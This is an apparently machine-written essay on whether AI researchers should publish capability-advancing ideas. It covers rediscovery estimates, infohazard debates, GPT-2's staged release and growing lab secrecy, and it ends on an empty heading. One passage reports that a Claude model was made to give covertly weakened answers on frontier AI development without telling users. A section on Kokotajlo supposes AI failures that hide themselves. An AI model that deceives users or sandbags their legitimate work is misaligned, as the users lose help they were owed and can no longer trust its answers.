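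Dividing the two years equally, so that each laboratory is responsible for eight months, would lead to bad decisions, as Parfit shows with an example. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can save them all. Four others are ready to do it, and you could either join them or go elsewhere and save ten people by yourself. Equal division would credit you with twenty lives for joining and only ten for going elsewhere. But the miners would be saved without you, so if you joined, you would save no one and the ten would die. Likewise, if two laboratories are certain to publish next month, the third can't prevent eight months of speed-up by keeping quiet.

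Parfit's rule is that an act harms people only if they would have been better off had the person acted differently. This matches Bostrom's way of valuing a discovery. But Parfit adds that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that *together* harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. If two people shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet would have killed, neither has made the victim worse off, given what the other did, but both have acted wrongly. The three laboratories are in a similar position if the early release does harm. The same isn't true of someone who merely passes on a method that one of them has already made famous, because the harm would have happened without that person.

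The missing 21 months give the laboratories a reason to talk to one another. Parfit thinks someone who did the best they could alone may still have acted wrongly if they could have persuaded the group to do something better. Physicists tried this in 1939, but their agreement failed when Joliot refused to join. Once the other laboratories have definitely refused, Parfit's argument gives the remaining one little reason to give up a real benefit for a silence that achieves nothing.

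Dividing an effect into equal shares can also make each person's contribution look too small. In another of Parfit's cases, a hundred miners will die unless all four available people help, so each of the four makes a difference of a hundred lives, not twenty-five. Similarly, if advanced AI depends on three ideas and each is known to only one laboratory, any of the three laboratories can delay it by keeping quiet. A researcher's silence therefore matters more when her rivals have different ideas that need hers to work than when they have the same idea, so she needs to know which is the case.

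She also has a motive to get this wrong, because she wants to write the post. Glover noticed that believing harmful acts are acceptable when they make no difference could be dangerous. According to Pomona College's summary, he worried that people would excuse terrible behaviour with bad arguments that it changed nothing.

### What secrecy costs safety research

Keeping ideas secret also has drawbacks, especially for people trying to make AI safe. Beren Millidge, who worked at the AI company Conjecture, describes several in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023). People often told Millidge that they had an idea too dangerous to share. When they eventually explained it, others had often published it years before, with mixed evidence that it worked. Someone who believes an idea is too dangerous to pursue has little reason to search the literature or run a test that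 could show otherwise. They also gain status by appearing brilliant and responsible, and nobody can check whether they deserve it.

Beren adds that where the literature seems to have a gap, many people may have tried and failed without publishing. This is a useful warning against trusting one's own sense that an idea is dangerous. But it rests on personal experience, and Beren could judge only the ideas that people were willing to explain, while those with the best ideas may have told nobody.

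Beren also argues that science depends on many people building on one another's work, including people nobody would have thought to include. In 2012 a program called AlexNet showed how well large neural networks could recognise images. If the experts of the time had kept all later advances to themselves, Beren writes, they would have shut out almost everybody who has contributed since, and progress would have been far slower. For someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, this is a reason to keep capability ideas secret. But Beren is mainly concerned with safety research, which secrecy would slow too. This makes it hard to decide whether to publish ideas that contribute to both capabilities and safety.

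Another participant in the debate thought this picture undervalued the few ideas that open up a field, such as Claude Shannon's theory of information, and that others then spend decades applying. Others doubted that even Shannon was so far ahead, because few people had faced the problem he solved. If such ideas exist in AI, publishing one could speed up development much more than publishing an ordinary improvement, and the number of researchers is a poor predictor of how soon someone else would find it.

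Beren would treat an idea as hazardous only if there is strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading conference, works on real systems at scale, is largely unknown in the field, and has no particular value for safety. The researcher's method probably meets the first and last of these conditions. Whether it meets the other two depends on how large a model she has tried it on and how carefully she has searched the literature. Beren opposes most secrecy, but says someone who has really found a new way to train models a hundred times faster should generally not share it. The researcher's method is only twice as efficient, so it falls somewhere between that and the ideas Beren thinks people worry about too much.

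Byrnes, who worries about pioneers working on very different kinds of AI, objects to requiring that an idea already work at scale, because the parts of a new design may do nothing impressive until someone has all of them. He also thinks the danger depends on who is speaking. Somebody has probably already proposed the next big idea, and a stranger repeating it will change nothing, but a famous researcher endorsing it in a conference speech might make a difference.

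#### Information about what models can do

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing such information are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI. His guess covers test results, descriptions of what models do well and badly, and small improvements to agents that are hard to separate from the test results.

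Christiano's main reason for publishing is that developers and governments take precautions according to what they think AI can do. A company that underestimates its own model may protect it too weakly against theft, or wrongly assume that the model can't distinguish a safety test from real use. Governments respond to dangerous capabilities when they know about them. Christiano thought that better understanding could realistically cut the risk by tens of percent. He thought the harm was smaller because the people pushing AI forward already have a good sense of what models can do, and are already trying so hard that extra enthusiasm has diminishing returns. He also expected any speed-up from early investment to be partly offset later.

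If somebody else would publish the same test results next month, the benefits and the harm of publishing now both shrink, but by Christiano's estimate the benefits are still 5 to 10 times as large as the harm. Even if the harm from faster development were five times what he thought, publishing would break even at the low end of his range and be worthwhile at the high end. But the estimate is only a guess, and Christiano helped to start the testing project whose results he wanted to share, although he says he supported the project because he already held this view.

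The ratio doesn't apply to the researcher's method, because a training method is most useful to people inside the companies, while test results mostly inform people outside them. A government might want to know that training now cost half as much, because its rules may be based on the assumption that dangerous models are expensive, but it wouldn't need to know how she did it. She could give officials that number privately, which would bring most of the benefit without helping her rivals.

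#### The call to stop publishing

In 2024 one safety researcher went much further than Byrnes and urged others to stop publishing almost all ideas about AI, including most safety research. The researcher argued that publishing usually helps the people trying to build powerful AI more than those trying to make it safe, because there are many more of them and they have an easier task. On this view, an idea that helps both groups can still do harm, because the outcome depends on which group finishes first. The researcher also rejected the excuse that an idea is "already out there", since ideas spread gradually and each further mention spreads them a little more.

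According to the post, one should not publish an idea if doing so helps capabilities more than safety, however small the effect. This rule avoids treating a small harm as no harm. It makes sense if withholding ideas has no downside, but the post's critics thought the downside would be large.

One of them made a rough calculation from the commonly cited ratio of more than ten capabilities researchers to every safety researcher. If the two groups are equally able, all the safety researchers together could speed up capabilities research by less than 10%, even if they worked on nothing else. If they stopped publishing and this halved the speed of their own work, safety research would slow down far more than capabilities research. The 50% is an assumption, but an example shows how much the result depends on it. Suppose that safety research and advanced AI are both ten years from completion, and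 that safety publications make capabilities research 10% faster.

| If safety researchers | Advanced AI arrives after | Safety research is complete after |
|---|---|---|
| Keep publishing | 10 years | 10 years |
| Stop, and work half as fast | 11 years | 20 years |
| Stop, but share privately and lose 5% of their speed | 11 years | 10.5 years |

So withholding results could help if safety researchers had a very good way to share them privately, but according to the post, no such way existed. The 10% is also the most that safety publications could add if the two groups are equally able. If they add 1%, stopping publication would delay advanced AI by only about five weeks, and even a 5% slowdown in safety research would leave it further behind than before. The calculation would be misleading if a few safety ideas helped capabilities far more than ordinary capabilities research does. Some people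 say this about RLHF, but Christiano disagrees.

Other critics thought the post overrated ideas, because developers already have more proposals than they can try and don't know which ones work. Outsiders can't easily tell what the leading companies already know, so they tend to overestimate how new an insight is. But one critic said that safety researchers should think again before publishing a trick they have found that makes training cheaper, such as a better way of setting a network's initial numbers, if they have confirmed it in small or medium-sized experiments.

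That is almost exactly what the researcher has. Most of these disagreements concern vague theories and safety research. This critic and Byrnes would both be wary of publishing a tested method with no special value for safety, and Beren might be too if the method clearly worked at scale.

### Interpretability and the H3 architecture

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network. Many safety researchers hope to use this work to detect whether an AI system is deceiving people, but engineers might also use it to build better networks. So it is a good test case for whether publishing safety work speeds up AI development.

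The best-known example is H3, a network architecture from December 2022. In most language models, attention compares each word in a text with the others, so for a text of length *n*, computation grows as *n*². H3 replaces most of the attention with a *state space model*, which reads the text in order and updates a running summary, so computation grows as *n* log *n*. When a text grows from 1,000 words to 100,000, attention needs 10,000 times as much computation, while the state space model needs about 170 times as much.

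Earlier state space models had been worse than attention at language. H3's designers drew on a paper by Anthropic researchers about *induction heads*, parts of a network that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. They used a simple version of this task to find out what state space models were missing, then built H3 to do it. Another architecture, Hyena, built on H3 and cited the same Anthropic paper.

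When safety researchers discussed the H3 architecture in 2023, one interpretability researcher said that several papers had credited interpretability research for an improvement, but that as far as they knew, none of these improvements had made it into the best models. H3 has since proved more important than that suggested. Tri Dao, one of its designers, later helped create Mamba, a simpler architecture that reused part of H3's design, and NVIDIA has released language models that combine Mamba with attention.

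Published interpretability work has therefore contributed to at least one useful line of capabilities research. It is much harder to show that the work drove the gains. State space models came from separate mathematical research on how to summarise long sequences, and researchers already had other tests of whether a network could recall something it had read. H3's designers might have found the weakness by comparing their models with transformers on easy tasks, in which case the Anthropic paper saved them some months of looking. There is no sign that interpretability accounts for much of overall AI progress.

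The safety benefits of interpretability research have been hard to demonstrate. One critic of open publication could name only one new alignment method that had come out of it by 2023, a way of steering a model by adding numbers to its internal activity. Others replied that there were more, and that it was unfair to judge research aimed at general understanding by its immediate uses. The critic suggested that researchers study something specific to safety, such as how models represent goals, because general discoveries about networks are more likely to help people trying to improve them.

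In 2023, two interpretability researchers considered whether their field should keep publishing and found no general answer. They expected the risk to grow as the field succeeded, because a better understanding of networks helps both safety and capabilities. The lack of capability gains by then might only mean that interpretability wasn't yet good enough to help with either. They also thought that a few publications would have most of the impact, so a record of harmless papers is little evidence that the next one will be harmless. They recommended publishing most work widely, but first showing anything with high potential to advance capabilities to a small group of trusted people.

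The experts they consulted disagreed about how soon caution would be necessary. One wanted to publish almost everything and thought the field had much bigger problems. Another thought that barriers to sharing would damage a young field that needed academics. This expert also thought that newcomers in particular worried far too much, since a first project was very unlikely to advance capabilities by accident. A third expected interpretability to produce serious capability improvements before it produced enough understanding to make AI safe. This expert wanted researchers at different organisations to share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

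Such a network would reduce the downside of waiting, because safety researchers could use an idea before anyone published it. But the network would have to grow to be useful, and each new member could leak the idea or take it to a new employer. In a related discussion, someone asked for examples of trusted groups sharing ideas across organisations, and the person who had proposed this kind of sharing had none to offer.

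## What do AI labs keep back, and why?

AI companies constantly have to decide whether to publicise their ideas, and they keep back far more than they did in 2019. They may do so for safety, because publishing could help people misuse AI or bring dangerous systems sooner. They may also want to stop rivals from copying their work, or to keep it from thieves and hostile governments. A company can have all of these reasons at once, so the one it gives is not always the one that mattered most.

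### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest of its four GPT-2 models, and kept back the three larger ones, along with the training code and data. OpenAI (2019) admitted that some researchers could reproduce the full model and release it themselves. It hoped that only a few organisations would be able to do so at first, and that the field could use the time to discuss the risks. It released the second model in May, the third in August and the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

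By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had released a full-size copy. Later that month two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models before, released one. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that the computing time, which Google donated, was worth about $50,000, and reported scores similar to OpenAI's on most tests. They thought it reasonable to release the model because so many other people could do the same, and because such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text.

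OpenAI's nine-month plan therefore kept a model of this quality off the internet for about six months. It did less to hold back large companies, since NVIDIA had trained a version of GPT-2 more than five times as big by August. The students took much of their code from Grover, the University of Washington's fake-news generator. Grover's designers had withheld their own largest models when they announced it, but their code was enough for the students to get round OpenAI's restriction.

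It is less clear whether the six-month delay was needed. It allowed some useful research, but there is no sign that it prevented any harm. Outside partners used the time to study how extremists might adapt GPT-2, and OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, a rate it considered too low to rely on. When OpenAI released the full model, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and readers found the model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72).

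### From withheld models to withheld methods

OpenAI and DeepMind also delayed publishing their next large models, with less publicity. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper about four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind its Gopher paper about nine months earlier. He thought both companies had waited partly to understand the possible harms first.

The model of rediscovery gives a rough idea of what such a delay achieves. If others would take *w* months on average to find an idea, with a steady chance of success, then holding it back for *D* months delays them on average by

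*w*(1 − e^(−*D*/*w*)) months

This is always less than *D*, because the others sometimes find the idea before the delay ends. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws, it would have taken six months for anyone else to discover what such a model could do. On that figure, OpenAI delayed its rivals by about three months by keeping quiet for four extra months.

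In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on making advanced AI safe, announced that it would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. It feared that its work could help others build powerful AI, and it didn't want its researchers to have to judge how dangerous an idea was before they could think it through. MIRI had no product to sell, which makes this a clear case of secrecy for the sake of safety. Two years later it reported that the research had largely failed, so the secrecy probably kept little of use from other AI developers.

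When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it stopped describing its methods. Its technical report left out the model's size, design, hardware, data and training method, and OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was mainly to keep commercial rivals from quickly copying OpenAI's achievement. He expected safety to become an important reason later, as models grew more capable.

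Google DeepMind followed in 2025 with stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to the *Financial Times*, which spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher who couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now. Google published the transformer in 2017, and every large language model company has profited from it. Google also patented parts of the design, but nobody has paid the company for it, as the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla remarked to the Chinese news outlet cited earlier. DeepMind told the *Financial Times* that it was still committed to publishing research.

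Suppose a company with such an embargo had found the researcher's method. If her five rival groups all publish what they find, one of them would find the method in 4.8 months on average, and a six-month embargo would delay them by 3.4 months. The company would also run a 71% risk that one of them would publish first and take the credit. If none of them publish, a single rival would need two years on average to find the method, and the embargo would delay it by 5.3 months. Embargoes work best when other groups also withhold their findings, so each company that adopts one gives the others more reason to do the same.

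### How closed have the labs become?

In 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that in every later year until AI transformed the world, the three leading developers of language models would publish less freely on average than they did then. So far he has been right. Most of the developers he studied had disclosed their models' design and nearly all the training settings. By 2026, according to Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had stopped disclosing even the parameter count, dataset size and training length for several of their largest systems.

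A separate index, which scores companies on how much they reveal about their models, showed a general decline in 2025. Among the six companies it had covered every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth (Stanford University, 2025). Meta had released its Llama 4 models without a technical report.

These measures cover what companies disclose about finished models. They don't show what share of their ideas the companies publish, and an outsider couldn't work that out without knowing about the unpublished ones. The survey of private AI companies by Ioannidis and colleagues comes a little closer, since it counted papers and the people who wrote them. OpenAI was the most cited company, with nearly 40% of all the citations in the sample, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more of the papers. That total includes staff,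 in sales for instance, who were never likely to lead papers.

Meta released Llama 4's trained model without describing its methods, a new pattern that many researchers would once have thought backwards. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 people who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought the same of the trained model. The survey also found that 59% favoured pre-publication review for work that might do harm. The companies have adopted review too, but DeepMind's version seems to protect Google at least as much as the public.

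### Telling the motives apart

If a company cared only about safety, it would hold back ideas that make AI more capable but publish its safety results, including the embarrassing ones. A company that cared only about profit would hide whatever helps its rivals or makes its products look bad. By this test, DeepMind's rules look largely commercial. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the *Financial Times* the company had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Self-interest is a less obvious reason for holding back the work on OpenAI, though Google may have wanted to avoid provoking a rival into publishing similar work about Google's models.

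Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, left DeepMind in 2025 partly because it had become much harder to get papers approved. He worked on security and privacy, so the obstacles affected research that protects people as well as research that makes AI more capable. Google was also late to publish safety information about its products, which a wish to slow down AI can't explain. It had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, but it published the first safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after making the model available, and Fortune (2025) described the document as simplified and six pages long.

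Anthropic has the most explicit policy of holding back research for safety reasons. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) separates work that makes AI more capable from work that makes it safe or checks whether it is. Anthropic generally doesn't publish capabilities work "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It gives the example of research that makes language models more efficient, so the researcher's method would stay private if she worked there.

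This policy is also good for business. A company with no interest in safety could have made the same cuts that Anthropic made to METR's report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* likewise provides for published reports on catastrophic risks, with details of its training methods removed. Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence of a safety motive. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It may have given up a large lead in a new market. But it was a young company that might not have been ready to sell a product, so it could have given up less than it seems in hindsight.

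In 2026 Anthropic tried a new kind of restriction, withholding its model's help with AI development. If AI systems can find training methods, a company that sells access to a strong model is also selling its rivals a way to rediscover its ideas. Anthropic therefore had Claude Fable 5 recognise requests for help with developing frontier language models and give less effective answers, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage". In June Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible, though Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, would have preferred it to remove them. The limits could slow dangerous work elsewhere, and they could equally protect Anthropic's lead.

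Companies are also holding back whole models again, as OpenAI did in 2019. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered a model the company had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, guessed that the model might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to accelerate other developers. Parekh (2026), in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, summarises an Axios story which reported that by November many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable models. They were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all.

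### Why Chinese companies publish more

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published more about their methods, as their papers on R1 and Muon show. However, DeepSeek and Alibaba both ranked in the bottom half of Stanford's 2025 transparency index, which covers much more than training methods.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained why the company shares its work in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He thought secrecy could protect a company only briefly in such a fast-changing field, and that it hadn't stopped others from catching up with OpenAI. He saw DeepSeek's staff as its lasting advantage, and said talented engineers like to see other people build on their work. Researchers make the same argument for posting their own work, but Liang's company could lose a great deal if he is wrong.

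Chinese AI companies may have less to lose by publishing than their American competitors. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A company that is behind and has little revenue to protect can gain users and a reputation by giving its work away. Publishing can also suit a rich company if it sells something else. NVIDIA gives away software for training large models, and people who use it need NVIDIA's chips.

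If this is the main reason for it, the openness may not last. OpenAI published freely when it was a small laboratory trying to attract researchers, and Meta was the most open of the companies in Stanford's index two years before it came last. A Chinese company that took the lead would have the same reasons to stop publishing freely. Cottier expected other groups to keep responding to the leaders' secrecy with open models until at least 2027. He thought this would probably decline afterwards, because the leaders would be too far ahead or because even the followers would consider open release too risky.

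### When do labs say that others will get there?

Since at least 2019, companies have cited the likelihood of rediscovery as a reason to release their work. When OpenAI released the second version of GPT-2, it noted that many others could already train an equally good model. Google's stated policy that year was to review research for possible abuse before sharing it. One factor in the review was the research's "nature and uniqueness", which presumably includes whether others already have something similar. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, quote that policy and list rediscovery among the reasons people doubt that withholding research does any good. They reply that a delay can still help if people use it to build defences, as software companies do when they fix a flaw before anyone announces it.

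Anthropic has often used the same reasoning to justify building powerful AI. It argues that if such systems are coming regardless, it is better for safety-focused developers to be at the frontier than to leave it to developers less focused on safety. It also argues that many safety methods can only be tested on large models.

A company that keeps a method secret for commercial reasons assumes that its rivals won't soon find it themselves. If DeepMind expected rivals to find an idea within three weeks, a six-month embargo would gain it only about three weeks and would probably lose it the credit. Sutskever's explanation of the secrecy around GPT-4 makes sense only if rivals would have taken much longer to catch up without the details. These companies know more than anyone about what their competitors are likely to find, and they have money at stake. Their secrecy is therefore some evidence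 that rivals would be slow to rediscover their best methods, though a cautious manager may also keep things secret out of habit.

A company can consistently believe that its rivals will almost certainly build powerful AI by some route but are unlikely to find one particular training method soon. The record of AI research fits this, since groups often work on the same problem but seldom publish the same solution. However, it would be inconsistent to assume that publishing a paper speeds rivals up and releasing a model doesn't, because an impressive product also speeds them up by showing them what is possible and attracting investment.

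According to Anthropic's 2023 document, the company held Claude back while it was well ahead of what the public could use, and released it once the gap had narrowed and a release would speed up development less. This applies the idea of a head start to a product in the same way as to a paper. Such a rule is hard to keep while competing for customers, and by 2026 Anthropic was selling models among the strongest available.

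### How ideas get out anyway

Ideas can leave a company without being published, most obviously when the people who have them change jobs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Zeki, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left Google within a day of each other in June. Shazeer, who helped lead the Gemini project, went to OpenAI, and Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on proteins, went to Anthropic.

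The law forbids such people to take documents or trade secrets with them, but they still remember which approaches worked. Someone who has spent a year on an embargoed method will at least know which approaches aren't worth trying. What a new employer learns this way is more useful than a bare announcement and harder for outsiders to see. It also goes to the companies best able to use it, while the researcher's students and small companies can't hire someone like Shazeer.

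Secrecy may also make people leave. Zeki's founder pointed out that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with its tighter publication rules, which may have put off people who had joined to do open research. DeepMind was hiring about twelve people in these roles for each one it lost in the spring of 2023, and about two by the summer of 2026. There are plenty of other explanations, including rivals' very high salaries and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. But if the rules contributed, DeepMind's attempt to keep papers from its competitors also led some of the people who wrote them to join those competitors.

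Another route is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025, OpenAI claimed to have some evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation copies what a model can do, but it wouldn't help rivals discover the researcher's method, because a model's answers don't show how it was trained or what the training cost. It could still make the method less valuable to her, since a rival that can copy the result cheaply has less need for an efficient way to produce it from scratch.

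Theft is the hardest route to measure. In 2022 Cottier knew of no case in which someone had stolen a model like GPT-3, but he noted that a fully successful theft would go unnoticed. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI #192* that in October 2026 security testers got into Anthropic's internal Slack, its workplace chat system, through flaws in other companies' software. A spy with the same access could have learned more than most papers reveal, including which experiments had failed. If hostile governments can already read such messages, a company that doesn't publish its methods is hiding them mainly from academics, the public and its less ruthless competitors.

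### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, once thought openness about advanced AI was bad for humanity. He expected openness to cause an intense race, which someone would win by neglecting safety or by using AI to seize power. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he explains why he changed his mind. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system at least as good as the best humans at every mental task.

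Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after first having it. He predicted that a company with AGI would hide it for longer, because it would fear a public backlash, a government shutdown and faster competition. Meanwhile, it would use the AGI to automate research and build more powerful systems. A few dozen people would have to decide whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thought they would most likely mistake an unsafe system for a safe one, because some failures lead an AI to hide them. If the system instead did as it was told, the same small group would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

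He no longer thinks that secrecy prevents a race. He argues that rivals will go about as fast as they can whatever a company announces, and that the Chinese government will find out through spying. He compares this with the atomic bomb project, which the American government hid from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This is the "they would find out anyway" argument applied to news instead of methods. If he is right, secrecy mostly affects the people who might have objected.

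Kokotajlo wants AI companies to report their best internal test results once AI passes certain thresholds, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to their internal models, and publish their reasons for thinking that the models are safe. He thinks this could put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking for danger. He doesn't want companies to publish everything, and terrorists would still not get the models themselves. He admits that some dangerous people would learn some things sooner, and says he isn't confident in the details.

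Kokotajlo's argument concerns what AI can do and whether it is safe, so someone could accept all of it and still tell the researcher not to publish a cheaper training method. But outsiders may need to know how a company trained a model before they can judge whether it is safe, and Anthropic removes that information from its risk reports.

The strongest reply is the view he gave up, which depends on whether rivals could still increase their effort. They could in 2020, when GPT-3 prompted DeepMind to put more into language models, and ChatGPT later had a similar effect on Google and Microsoft. Companies now spend vastly more, but a firm that learned its competitor had AGI could still move staff and chips from serving customers to research, cut its safety testing, or ask its government for help. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is most dangerous when a small lead decides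 the race, which may well be the case once a company is using AGI to improve AGI.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay raised a different objection, that publicity would not spread power. The commenter argued that whoever chooses a superhuman AI's goals has the power, and that the government would probably take over if a company announced it was about to choose them. The commenter saw no reliable way for humanity as a whole to decide. This may be right about power, but it doesn't weaken the case for outside checking, since ten thousand researchers could find a fault in a model without having any say over its goals.

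If a company keeps its strongest models internal, as some employees want, outsiders can't misuse them or copy their answers. But the company can still use them to build the next ones, with few people in a position to check the result. Whittlestone and Ovadya raised part of this problem in 2019, warning that withholding research could concentrate power in a few wealthy groups. They suggested having established institutions oversee such decisions, so that labs could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping their advances to themselves.

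## How can someone with such an idea decide?

Most capability ideas save less than the researcher's method. Suppose an engineer at a small company finds a trick that cuts the cost of training a language model by 10% and wonders whether to post it. He can work through seven questions in order, because later answers depend on earlier ones. The numbers here are illustrative, and anyone else using the procedure should substitute their own.

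| Question | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Who would learn of it that doesn't know already? | Six of the ten large laboratories, and all outsiders (universities and small companies) |
| 2. How soon would they find it? | Two years on average for each laboratory working alone, and never for outsiders |
| 3. Would the finders publish? | One in three would |
| 4. How long is the head start? | 11 months for a laboratory, 17 months for outsiders |
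| 5. How much sooner does advanced AI arrive? | 7 days |
| 6. What misuse does it allow meanwhile? | As much harm as 1 day |
| 7. What good does it do meanwhile? | As much good as 4 days' delay |

The 11-month figure comes from the rediscovery model, with six groups instead of five. Outsiders wait longer because they can learn the trick only by reading about it, and there is a 9% chance that none of the six laboratories ever publishes it. If the trick will be obsolete in five years, the outsiders' average wait is 17 months.

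For the fifth answer, the engineer considers three possibilities. He gives a 10% chance to advanced AI arriving during the head start, in which case the trick brings it forward by 35 days if efficiency triples every year. He gives a 50% chance to it arriving later, after AI has begun to speed up its own development, in which case about 17 days of the gain last if *b* is 0.5. In the remaining 40% of cases, none of the gain lasts. The average is 12 days, but this applies only if the laboratory that builds advanced AI first didn't already have the trick. Six of the ten laboratories don't have it, so he multiplies by 0.6 and gets about 7 days.

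He measures both harm and good in units of the harm he thinks would come from advanced AI arriving a day sooner. The harm from publicising the idea comes to 8.2 units and the good to 4, so he should keep quiet.

This conclusion is fairly robust. If all the finders would publish, both head starts shrink to four months, but the harm is still about three times the good. Doubling the good or halving the effect on AI's arrival doesn't change the conclusion either.

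The decision could reverse, however, depending on which four laboratories already have the trick. The engineer treated all ten as equally likely to build advanced AI first, which gave a 60% chance that the winner lacks the trick. If the four include the leaders, that chance might be only 10%. The harm then falls to 2.2 units while the good stays at 4, so he should publish. Publishing does more good than harm whenever the chance is below 25%. If he can't tell whether it is 60% or 10%, he should use the average, 35%, and keep quiet.

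He can't easily check this input, because the leading laboratories publish so little. The calculation also leaves out the danger of a closer race, which could reverse the conclusion again.

### Would the idea help attackers or defenders more?

The engineer's figure for misuse is little more than a guess. To think about misuse, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest comparing how much a publication helps people who want to cause harm with how much it helps those trying to prevent it.

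Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have got the knowledge anyway, or if they can't use it. Their ability to use it depends on whether they read and understand research, and on what else they need besides the publication. They may also use defensive knowledge for attacks, for instance by studying a detector to learn how to evade it.

Defenders may also already know about the danger or be unable to act on the warning. How much the warning helps them depends too on how many people will start working on a defence, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

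The claim that attackers would find an idea anyway is often true of the most capable attackers, such as governments, and false of the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend considering the whole population of wrongdoers. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, make the same point about dangerous biology. Publishing an easily rediscovered idea does little harm if the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated ones, since they probably have it or soon will. Publishing it can still be risky if there are many unsophisticated attackers, because many of them would never have had it.

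Disclosure suits software flaws relatively well, because the maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Many defences against the misuse of AI have none of these advantages, because such misuse often exploits the way people live and work together. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up.

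Detecting the fake voice instead would require telephone companies to monitor private calls, and the system would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also train their AI to get past a detector. Filtering Grover's fake news articles with a detector left articles that were harder to detect.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that a significant fraction of AI publications would do more harm than good to security. They base this on comparing examples, without counting cases, and deliberately leave out the other benefits of science. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that the rules for disclosing software flaws suit AI, but it isn't enough for the engineer to decide what to do about his trick.

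His trick barely helps defenders, since cheaper training doesn't help anyone recognise a fake voice. It doesn't help attackers much either, because few of them are just 10% short of affording a dangerous model. But Lewis and colleagues warn that information is especially hazardous when it can make up for whatever attackers lack, and a cheaper training method can make up for a lack of money. Small savings also add up, and seven tricks like his would halve the cost of training if their savings multiply. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to judge the whole line of research as well as the individual paper.

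### Between silence and full publication

The engineer has options between posting everything and saying nothing. Whittlestone and Ovadya divide the choice into what to release, when, and to whom. Each option below removes a different part of the head start.

| Option | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Wait six months | About 4.5 of the laboratories' 11 months | The other 6.5 months |
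| Share it privately | The whole head start for everyone not told, unless it leaks | The head start of the people told |
| Publish the result without the method | The time saved by knowing how to do it | The time saved by knowing that it works |
| Publish without promotion | The head start of people who would only have noticed it through publicity | The head start of people already searching |
| Ask a laboratory or an official body first | The time it takes them to answer | Whatever they advise releasing, plus the laboratory's own head start |

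Waiting removes 40% of the laboratories' head start but only 28% of the outsiders' head start, because the outsiders would otherwise have waited longer. It therefore improves the balance of good and harm, but not enough to change the conclusion in the engineer's example.

Sharing the idea privately could get it to safety researchers at once. But if the person who has it tells ten people, and each has a 5% chance of leaking it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will.

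#### Google's hidden circuits

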